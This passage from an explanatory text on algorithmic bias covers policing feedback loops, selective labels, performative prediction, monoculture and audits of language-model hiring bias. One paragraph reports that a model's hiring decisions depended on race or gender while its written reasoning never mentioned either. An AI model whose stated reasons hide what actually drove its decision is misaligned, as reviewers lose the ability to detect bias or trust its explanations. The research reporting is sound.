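Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police records show 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. Each week a single patrol goes to the district with more recorded crimes and records five more there. After ten weeks the totals are 61 and 10. Every record is true, but someone who used them to measure crime would conclude that one district has about six times as much as the other.

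The example assumes that only patrols generate records, that patrols don't deter crime, and that they always go to the district with the most records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, relax the last assumption. In their model, officers are sent to districts at random, with each district's probability equal to its share of the records. They prove that when crime is equal across districts, the split of patrols settles at a random level that depends on chance early in the process. If the districts start with 11 and 10 records and each crime found adds one, the first district's share of patrols would average 52 percent but could plausibly settle anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters.

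If crime rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Let x be the first district's share of the records, and let λ₁ and λ₂ be the chances that a visit finds a crime in the first and second districts. The probability that the next record comes from the first district is

xλ₁ / [xλ₁ + (1 − x)λ₂]

With rates of 10 and 11 percent and x at one half, the formula gives 47.6 percent, which is the first district's true share of crime. But patrols follow the records, so x falls, and once it reaches 47.6 percent the formula gives 45.2 percent. The share keeps falling until every patrol goes to the district with the 11 percent rate.

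Ensign and her co-authors correct for this by discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. If one district receives 90 percent of patrols and the other receives 10 percent, the system drops 90 percent of the crimes discovered in the first and 10 percent of those discovered in the second. It then adds records in proportion to 0.9 × 0.1 × λ₁ and 0.1 × 0.9 × λ₂, so the effect of the patrols cancels out. The correction works only if patrols are assigned at random. In the opening example, the top district gets every patrol, so the system would discard everything found there. The records would stay at 11 and 10, and the patrol would still never visit the other district.

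Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. In a test with two Oakland districts, the busier one should have received 57 percent of patrols, but it ended up with all of them when the system used only patrol records. If residents' reports count equally with patrol records, the paper's formula gives it about 60 percent. That calculation assumes that residents everywhere are equally likely to report crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which districts where victims reported less crime got fewer predicted hotspots than they should have, and so too little protection.

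In the best-known simulation, described in *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial crime-forecasting program, on real police records of drug crimes in Oakland. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although a national health survey implied that drug use was spread fairly evenly. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents.

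That twofold gap came from the existing records. To study amplification, Lum and Isaac added 20 percent to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent police, and its predictions became increasingly concentrated on the same places. They assumed that extra patrols would find extra crime, so the simulation shows only what would follow if that were true.

Critics pointed out that people do not always use drugs where they live and that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* answers that about 65 percent of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It correctly adds that the feedback result does not depend on where people use drugs.

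Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive methods with traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with high past crime. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some runs it over-policed White neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias may differ between cities. There is less evidence from actual patrols, but a field trial by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, reported in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant racial difference in arrests.

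### Missing outcomes for people who were refused

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases receive a label. Employers likewise see how well people work only if they hire them, and courts observe reoffending only among people they released.

Suppose 85 percent of applicants in each of two towns would repay, and a lender serves any town where its records show a repayment rate of at least 80 percent. It begins with ten loans in each. Nine borrowers repay in the first town but, by bad luck, only seven do in the second. The lender withdraws from the second town, and its estimate of 70 percent never changes because it makes no new loans there. Further lending tends to correct errors in applicants' favour, but an error against them can last indefinitely if it stops the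 lending.

A lender is more likely to underestimate the repayment rate of a small group by chance. If the true rate is 85 percent, the rate in a sample of ten loans will fall below 80 percent about 18 percent of the time, compared with about once in a thousand for a sample of 500. A lender with no prejudice could therefore exclude a minority simply because it had little experience of lending to them.

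These figures follow from ordinary probability if a lender behaves this way. Real lenders may also learn how rejected applicants repaid other creditors, which would weaken the effect. A more reliable remedy is to approve a small random sample of applicants below the threshold. Some of them will default, but without their outcomes auditors cannot check for equal opportunity, because they cannot calculate what share of the people who would have repaid were rejected.

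### Models trained on the output of earlier models

An agency can also record a model's flags as though investigators had confirmed them, and a new model trained on those records then learns to imitate the old one. Amsterdam's first model widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants by 5.8 percentage points, to 18.5. A second model trained on those flags would have left the gap at 18.5 points if it had copied them exactly, or increased it to 24.3 if it had widened the gap by the same amount again. Independent checks by staff would interrupt this process, though experiments have found that people can pick up biases from AI.

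Something similar may have happened to Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches and over-predicted cases from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac report a common explanation that Google had begun suggesting flu-related searches to people who did not have flu, so its estimates were based partly on searches it had prompted.

Language models raise the same concern because they increasingly train on text that other models generated. Shumailov and co-authors showed in 2024 that when each model in a series trains on the output of the one before, rare material tends to disappear first. Sampling explains part of this. Suppose 1 percent of records describe members of a small group, and each new model trains on 100 records generated by its predecessor. The chance that a given sample contains nobody from the group is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. If that happens, no later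 model can learn about the group from this source. Adding fresh human data prevents the loss from being permanent. The claim that losing rare material this way would widen gaps in hiring or lending is still an inference, though a reasonable one.

### Predictions that change what they predict

In the outcome loop, a prediction changes the outcome being predicted. Perdomo and co-authors named this performative prediction in 2020. Pagan and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges people it considers risky a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes them more likely to default.

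A simple version shows how a gap could grow. Let a be the share of a group that would default if the interest rate did not respond to predicted risk, and let b measure how strongly defaults respond to the prediction. If the bank retrains after each round, and dₜ is its prediction in round t, then

dₜ₊₁ = a + b × dₜ

As long as b is between 0 and 1, the predictions settle at a/(1 − b). Suppose a is 10 percent for one group and 15 percent for another, and b is 0.5 for both. The bank first predicts that 10 and 15 percent will default. At the interest rates it then charges, 15 and 22.5 percent default. The bank raises its predictions to match, and in the next round 17.5 and 26.25 percent default. Over further rounds, the figures approach 20 and 30 percent.

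The gap between the groups has doubled, from 5 points to 10, and the bank's forecasts are now exactly right. An auditor checking calibration would find nothing wrong, because the forecasts helped to cause the outcomes they are compared with. To detect the problem, the auditor would need evidence of what would have happened at a different interest rate, for instance from a trial that varied the rate at random.

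Perdomo and co-authors proved for a much broader class of models that repeated retraining settles down if outcomes do not respond too strongly to predictions, though not necessarily at the best available point. How much any real gap would widen depends on the equivalent of b, which cannot be found by proof alone. Some predictions also make themselves less accurate. If patrols deter crime, sending more of them to a district because its crime is forecast to be high will make that forecast too high.

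### Fairness rules with delayed effects

Fairness rules can cause harm through the feature loop, a possibility that Liu and co-authors studied in 2018 under the name "delayed impact". They examined how a group's credit scores change after a bank adopts a fairness rule, assuming that scores rise when people repay and fall when they default.

Suppose repayment raises a score by 50 points, default lowers it by 100, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. For a borrower who repays with probability p, the expected change is

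50p − 100(1 − p) = 150p − 100

In this model, lending to someone raises their score on average only if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. A bank that lends to people with at least a 75 percent chance of repaying will therefore raise the average score of any group it lends to. Suppose a regulator requires demographic parity, and one group has fewer applicants above 75 percent. The bank must then approve more people from that group. If the additional borrowers have a 70 percent chance of repaying, their scores rise by 5 points on average, but if their chance is 60 percent, their scores fall by 10.

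A modest adjustment can therefore help a group that a larger one would harm. Liu and co-authors proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the distribution of scores. The result is a good reason to estimate a rule's effects before imposing it. It is a weaker argument against fairness rules in general, because a credit score is an incomplete measure of welfare. Someone who defaults may still have gained from what the loan paid for, and a refusal can harm an applicant even if it doesn't change their score.

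Others may respond to refusal by not applying again, which is the sampling loop. Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform with 1,000 users, split almost equally between two groups, one less interested in the content than the other. Users who received no recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from the group that was larger at the time. The less interested group shrank from 504 people to 89. The size of the fall depends on the simulation's starting values, but the example shows why equal treatment of current applicants may be misleading if many members of one group have already given up.

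### Many institutions using the same model

A feedback loop takes time to build up, whereas a shared model can affect a whole market at once. In an algorithmic monoculture, many institutions rely on the same or similar algorithms. This could lower the overall quality of decisions and lead every institution to reject the same person.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when firms share a hiring algorithm, the overall quality of their hires can fall even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can use its own staff to rank candidates or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Under fairly general conditions, there is some level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does better individually by choosing the algorithm, but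 the two firms together would hire better candidates if both relied on staff.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. Each firm's staff rank the candidates correctly half the time and otherwise put them in a random order. The two hires are then worth 4.54 in total, on average. An algorithm that is right 53 percent of the time is the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, the average total falls to 4.53, because the second firm has to hire the runner-up on the same list. If that list is wrong, the firm's own staff might have caught the error.

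The loss in this example is tiny. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on such losses in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. The theorem shows that a more accurate tool does not always improve a market, but it gives little reason to expect a large decline.

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an algorithm used across a whole sector can shut a person out of that sector entirely. An applicant rejected by one eccentric manager can apply elsewhere, but applying elsewhere does not help if every employer uses the same score.

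Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the number of people left without work depends mainly on the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one person from a pool of 100 candidates, ten are left without work whether or not the firms share a ranking. Even with a shared ranking, the second firm may hire someone the first rejected, because the first firm's favourite is no longer available and the runner-up moves to the top. Monoculture may change who is left out, but they think it is far from clear that it makes excluding a particular race or gender more likely. They also think a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect.

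Creel argues that applicants have a chance at a job only if the algorithm passes them on to a human recruiter, so people whom a shared algorithm always screens out have no chance anywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that those people had a chance before they applied, and doubt that being considered is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job. Their arithmetic is persuasive for hiring, where places are limited, but applies less well to loans, because a bank can usually lend to everyone above its threshold. If all banks use the same score, someone wrongly scored below the threshold gets no loan, and nobody else necessarily gets one instead.

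### How far models make the same mistakes

Institutions that buy different models may still get similar decisions. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that shared components, such as training data, can make the outcomes of different machine-learning systems more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

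Later tests on other tasks gave similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91 percent. Asking a second model is therefore a poor substitute for an independent review.

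Language models also seem to be growing more similar. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measured agreement beyond chance and found a score of 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models and 0.178 for pairs of 2026 models. Models can agree without sharing errors, however, and the newer models also agreed more with human readers.

Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of candidates for the same kind of job. With 20 firms choosing independently, only 0.3 percent of candidates would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those candidates were presumably a poor match for the job, so this figure overstates how many were wrongly excluded.

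Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tried to separate agreement about qualifications from shared bias. They gave ten models pairs of invented candidates and varied the name and graduation date on one profile. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. The share of candidates excluded rose from 5.6 percent before post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, to 17.3 percent after it. Most of the increase arose because the models agreed more about qualifications, which may be an improvement. But 20.1 percent of older candidates were excluded, compared with 14.5 percent of younger ones, and differences in qualifications cannot explain that gap because the profiles were otherwise identical.

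The strongest measurements come from real job applications. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Pymetrics used 555 models for 1,746 positions and reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor session could hurt the same person in many applications.

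Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent received no recommendation. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 42 percent, about 3 percent would have been rejected for all four. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were rejected every time, again more than chance would predict. For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment in which other economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, rejections were no more clustered than they would be if the decisions were independent.

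The two datasets differ in the kinds of job and in what counts as success, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a shared vendor. Bommasani and colleagues also had no measure of how good the applicants were. Some people may have been rejected repeatedly because they were unsuited to the jobs they chose, in which case several competent assessors would also have rejected them. Yet when the researchers used 495 of the company's models to score 939 applicants, every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. In a further simulation, in which people applied more widely than they had in reality, they needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

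## Controlled experiments on language models and the people who use them

The pymetrics records show which applicants the software rejected, but not whether any of them would have done better under another name. Researchers can test this with a paired audit, in which they write two applications that differ only in the name.

### The human baseline

Economists developed the method to study employers. In the 2004 study mentioned earlier, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Employers called back about 6.5 percent of applicants with distinctively Black names and about 9.7 percent of those with distinctively White names, a 50 percent difference.

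Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran the larger experiment that served as a comparison for the pymetrics data. Black names again lowered the chance of a reply. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives the gap as 2.1 percentage points, while *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a gap of 1.6 points, adjusted for differences between employers and occupations. A review of more than 140 such experiments in 30 countries found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time.

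A name can also suggest income, education and citizenship, so these experiments measure the reaction to everything a name conveys, not just race.

### Fourteen models and one changed name

Gao and colleagues replaced the employer with a language model and otherwise stayed close to the design of Kline, Rose and Walters. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. The model received the advertisement's company, job title, location and date, and one candidate's profile, then answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. Each of 14 models judged 24,024 pairs, and 13 of them also judged pairs that differed in gender.

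The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest. Positive gaps favour White or male names and negative gaps favour Black or female ones. An asterisk marks a gap too small to distinguish from zero. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share of Black–White pairs in which the two candidates received different answers.

| Model | Answered "yes" | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Different answers |
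|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16* | −0.53 | 3.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03* | 8.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16* | −0.68 | 11.7% |
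| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | not tested | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured White names. Out of 24,024 pairs, it approved only the White candidate in 953 and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs gives the gap of 2.12 percentage points. If race made no difference, a split this uneven would almost never occur by chance.

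That gap is larger than the 1.6 percentage points cited for human employers, but the comparison is misleading because GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91 percent of candidates. A Black candidate was only about 2 percent less likely than a White one to get an interview, whereas employers in the 2004 study were a third less likely to call a Black applicant back. The model looks worse when rejections are counted, since it turned down Black candidates about a quarter more often than White ones. But it did little screening in this test, so the results do not show how large the gap would be if it had to be selective.

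Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four had no measurable gap. The results for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are weak because they would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Most of the later models also favoured women.

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training first pushed models towards favouring minority names and then, as the methods matured, towards neutrality. The first shift fits the data better than the second, since GLM-5.1, the newest model in the panel, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. But even the first shift depends on a single model from 2023, which may not have been typical. Model size might also matter, since Meta's smaller Llama model had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while its larger one had no measurable gap.

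A name can affect individual decisions even when the gap between groups is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in 11.7 percent of pairs, but these differences helped White candidates almost as often as Black ones and so cancelled out. Someone who lost an interview because of their name could complain under counterfactual fairness even though both groups did equally well. Some of the differences may be noise, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. The audit has no pairs of two White or two Black names for comparison.

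### Prompts closer to real hiring

An employer would probably give a model more information than a job title and a location. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this extra information matters. Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate almost eliminated racial and gender gaps, and Karvonen and Marks got the same result with simple prompts. They then kept the instructions against bias but added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10 percent.

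Adding details about Meta raised one Mistral model's racial gap from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of interviewing Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Phrases from Meta's careers page about wanting people from all backgrounds could have explained this direction, but the gaps were about as large after the researchers removed those phrases.

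The three commercial models had these gaps when they answered only yes or no, as in the audit by Gao and colleagues, but not when they wrote out their reasoning first. The gaps returned when the prompt asked for the top 10 percent of candidates.

In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés depended on the candidate's apparent race or gender. Its written reasoning never mentioned either, so a recruiter who read it would have found no sign of discrimination.

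Karvonen and Marks had more success when they altered the models' internal calculations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called vectors. The researchers averaged these vectors over descriptions of White people and over descriptions of Black people, and used the difference to find a direction u, of length one, that tracks race. If v is a vector that the model produces while reading a résumé, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u, the corrected vector is

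v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If the two averages along u are 2 and 4, the correction moves a résumé at 3.8 and a résumé at 2.1 to the same value, 3, so the next layer cannot use this direction to tell the candidates apart. The researchers made a similar correction for gender.

The method reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1 point. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so an employer that rents a closed model cannot use it without the developer's help.

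### Interviews and pay

The results for pay are different. Keita and colleagues took 2,484 public résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. The versions kept the same qualifications and past jobs but differed in name, title, pronouns and a line about memberships and languages. They also described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, suggested a salary for every version, once playing an ordinary recruiter and once playing a senior expert with fairness training.

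When told to consider the whole profile, every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, even in the expert role. Across the ten combinations of model and role, the gap ranged from 0.98 to 2.82 percent, or $756 to $2,715 a year. Differences by race varied much more from model to model.

A smaller experiment with 300 résumés and four of the models separated the candidate's identity from the descriptive wording. Some versions paired a man's name, title and pronouns with the wording used for women, and others did the reverse. Masculine wording raised the suggested salary in all eight combinations of model and role. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

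Whether the effect of wording counts as gender bias depends partly on where the words come from. A model that suggests higher pay for anyone described as decisive treats men and women described that way alike. But research on letters of recommendation has found that writers tend to describe women as warm and men as assertive, so a tool that processed such letters could pass on a disadvantage to women even if gender itself had no effect on its output.

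In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked older models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, separate questions about the same 120 résumés. Across all the models, a woman was about 14 percent more likely to be hired than an otherwise identical man. The models also generally rated women as better qualified, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered them less pay on average. The gap was under 3 cents in the dollar across all industries combined, though it reached 11 cents for one model in consulting.

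Neither telling the models to uphold diversity nor asking them for reasons consistently reduced the gaps, but asking for reasons made them up to 40 percent less likely to hire anyone.

### The wording of the advertisement

A job advertisement can also affect a model's advice. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (September 2026), Kitahara and Yamaguchi asked six small models to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The candidate's profile stated only their gender or race and that they were exploring new opportunities.

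Half of the 40 advertisements in the gender test used words such as "competitive", and the other half used words such as "collaborative". Women's average score was 6.72 for the competitive jobs and 7.53 for the collaborative ones, while men's scores were 6.85 and 7.11. Women scored almost the same as men for the competitive jobs and higher for the collaborative ones, so the wording mostly affected whether women had an advantage, although the paper calls the difference in their scores a penalty for women. The two kinds of advertisement also had different job titles, such as regional director and patient care coordinator, but women's scores still differed when the models saw only the descriptions.

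In the race test, both versions of each advertisement had the same job title. One version welcomed people from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which research on elite employers has linked to exclusion by race and class.

| Candidate's stated race or ethnicity | Inclusive wording | Exclusionary wording |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
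| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that exclusionary wording penalises non-White candidates, because their scores fell further than those of White candidates. But White candidates had the lowest average score under both kinds of wording, so on average the exclusionary phrases removed most of the other groups' advantage without putting them behind. The Mistral model was an exception, scoring non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones under exclusionary wording.

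The study also asked the models to play job seekers and rate their interest in each advertisement. Exclusionary wording lowered the ratings of simulated Black applicants by 1.60 points and those of simulated White applicants by 0.68. These results do not establish that such advertisements discourage minority applicants, because no actual job seekers took part, and people who need the income may apply anyway. Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge that the near-empty profiles probably exaggerated all of these effects, since the models had little information besides race or gender.

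### Dialect and other indirect cues

An applicant can reveal group membership without stating it, for example through dialect. In 2024 Hofmann and co-authors tested how models responded to African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. According to a summary by Keita and colleagues, the dialect led models to suggest less prestigious jobs, and efforts to make the models fairer hid this bias without removing it. The models tested are now several generations old.

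Newer experiments with another indirect cue have found gaps in the opposite direction. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni group to résumés without names. Some résumés mentioned Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others mentioned Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges. Removing names would therefore not stop a model from reacting to race.

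A model that favours graduates of Howard might still mark down an applicant who writes in African American English, because a college affiliation and a dialect are different cues. The gaps in favour of Black names in recent audits are therefore not evidence that bias against the dialect has gone away.

### Why the results point in different directions

Some of these studies find bias against women or Black candidates, and others find the reverse. The age of the models cannot fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o-mini produced both kinds of result. Gao and colleagues found that it was 1.85 points more likely to approve women for interviews, but Keita and colleagues found that it suggested higher salaries for men.

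Differences in the candidate profiles explain much of the contradiction. When Keita and colleagues separated the cues, a man's name, title and pronouns did not measurably raise GPT-4o-mini's salary estimates in either role, but the masculine wording did. The audit by Gao and colleagues contained no such wording, so the two studies measured reactions to different cues.

The direction of a model's bias can depend on the question, even when the cues are the same. Gerszberg and colleagues gave older models the same names and résumés for questions about hiring and pay. Most of these models favoured women in hiring but men in pay. Testing only one of these questions would have missed the bias in the other direction.

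The prompt can change the size of a gap, or create one where a simpler test shows none, as the company descriptions did. Results also vary with the type of model. Some hiring software uses embedding models, which convert a résumé and a job description into numbers and measure how similar they are. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2024 audit in which such models favoured White-associated names in 85 percent of comparisons. By contrast, each of the five chat models from 2024 in the table above either favoured Black names or showed no measurable gap.

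Opposite effects on overlapping groups can cancel out in an average. Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment with about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. A comparison by race alone could miss this pattern.

The direction of a gap in one test therefore does not reliably predict the direction in another. The more consistent finding is that names, pronouns and affiliations affect the output of many models when qualifications are identical.

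### People who follow biased advice

In most companies, a person still makes the final decision. One survey found that only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review in 2024. Human review protects applicants only if reviewers notice and correct biased advice.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 American adults from an online research panel, most of whom had little or no hiring experience. In each task, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were White men and two were equally qualified Black, Hispanic or Asian men. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any trial where a participant chose him, so every valid choice included two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

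The researchers simulated the AI advice, which let them control how biased it was. For the moderate bias, they copied the preferences of three real embedding models in a résumé-ranking test, and they also created a version that favoured non-White candidates equally strongly. The most biased advice recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose two White candidates and one non-White candidate.

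| AI advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate of each race | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favoured non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Always favoured White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Always favoured non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Without biased advice, participants showed no significant preference for either group. With moderately biased advice, they favoured White candidates about as often as the AI did. They slightly resisted the most extreme advice but still mostly followed it.

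Because every valid choice included at least one candidate from each group, the 90 percent figure corresponds to a 95 percent chance of an interview for each White candidate and 55 percent for each non-White one. It does not mean that non-White candidates were almost always rejected, but the difference between equally qualified people is still very large.

Even among participants who rated the recommendations as poor, advice that always favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs cut the chance of a mostly White selection by 44.6 percent.

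Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before the task may have helped. Participants who took it were about 13 percent more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices.

The experiment is good evidence that people often don't correct a biased recommendation, but it probably overstates how far professional recruiters would follow one. The candidates were equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by using the AI's advice to break a tie. Advice that favoured weaker candidates would be a harder test. Participants also had little time and did not have to work with the people they chose. Professionals who know their cases can behave differently, as in the child-protection trial mentioned earlier.

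The simulated bias was also much larger than the gaps Gao and colleagues found in their audit. A reviewer who followed a model with a gap of 1 or 2 points would normally reproduce a gap of about that size.

### People who learn a system's bias

People may also absorb a bias and apply it to cases where they have received no advice. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on this with 1,401 participants.

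In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder and half happier, but the participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on those answers. The model classified groups as "more sad" 65 percent of the time, amplifying the participants' bias by 12 percentage points.

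Unreliable labels explain why the gap grew. When the researchers trained the model on accurate labels with a 3-point tilt towards sadness, its bias was also 3 points. When they used random labels with the same tilt, it called every group sad. If the labels contain no other pattern, a model is right most often by always giving the more common answer, which here made it right 53 percent of the time. The same could happen with hiring and policing data, where records can be both inconsistent and slightly biased.

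A new group of participants then worked with the biased model. They judged each set of faces, saw the model's answer and could change their own. When the model disagreed, they switched 33 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for people who saw answers from other humans.

More importantly, participants' first answers changed, even though they gave them before seeing the model's. The share of "more sad" answers rose from 50 percent before they worked with the model to 61 percent in the last round. People who worked with human partners showed no significant change, partly because those partners were less biased than the model. The label also had an effect. When the researchers presented human answers as coming from an AI, participants switched 32 percent of the time and gradually became more biased.

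A second experiment showed that working with an algorithm can also make people more accurate. In it, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. One algorithm overstated the figure by about 25 percentage points, and working with it raised participants' own average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In a follow-up with longer exposure, the increase was 5.0 points. Working with an algorithm that was always correct reduced the average size of participants' errors from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured effects were equally strong.

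The researchers also tested a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85 percent of the images showed White men. In a separate test, a hundred people picked the most likely financial manager from six faces of different races and genders. They chose White men 32 percent of the time at first and more often after seeing the generated images. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

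People reading a job application have more time and information than people judging faces in half a second. The results show that this kind of learning can happen, but they do not give a reliable estimate of how much a recruiter's judgement would change after months of using a biased tool.

### What laboratory tests leave unknown about commercial products

None of the language-model audits described above tested a finished hiring product. A vendor may use one of the same models but add its own instructions, remove names, combine the model's answer with other scores or rank applicants against each other. The company descriptions used by Karvonen and Marks were a much smaller change, yet they moved one model's gap by 9 points. Neither vendors nor critics can therefore assume that a product will match the audit results of its underlying model. Results can also go out of date when a vendor switches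 to a new model.

Paired tests also leave out differences between real applicants. A product that passed such a test could still reject far more applicants from one group by giving extra weight to expensive universities or unbroken careers. Whether that was justified would depend on how well those features predicted job performance, which the test cannot measure because its fictitious candidates are never hired.

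Wilson and colleagues describe independent fairness audits of AI hiring systems as exceedingly rare and vendors' own statements about fairness as often vague. Workday, a large supplier of screening software, faces a lawsuit claiming that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Experiments on general-purpose models cannot settle this claim, which depends on how Workday's own software scored applicants.

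## Audits of deployed systems using their own data

Testing a claim like the one against Workday requires the software's own scores and records, which outsiders rarely get. When researchers or journalists have obtained them, they could often tell whether a gap between groups came from the label, the training data or the threshold, and each of these faults needs a different remedy.

### A health-care score that predicted cost

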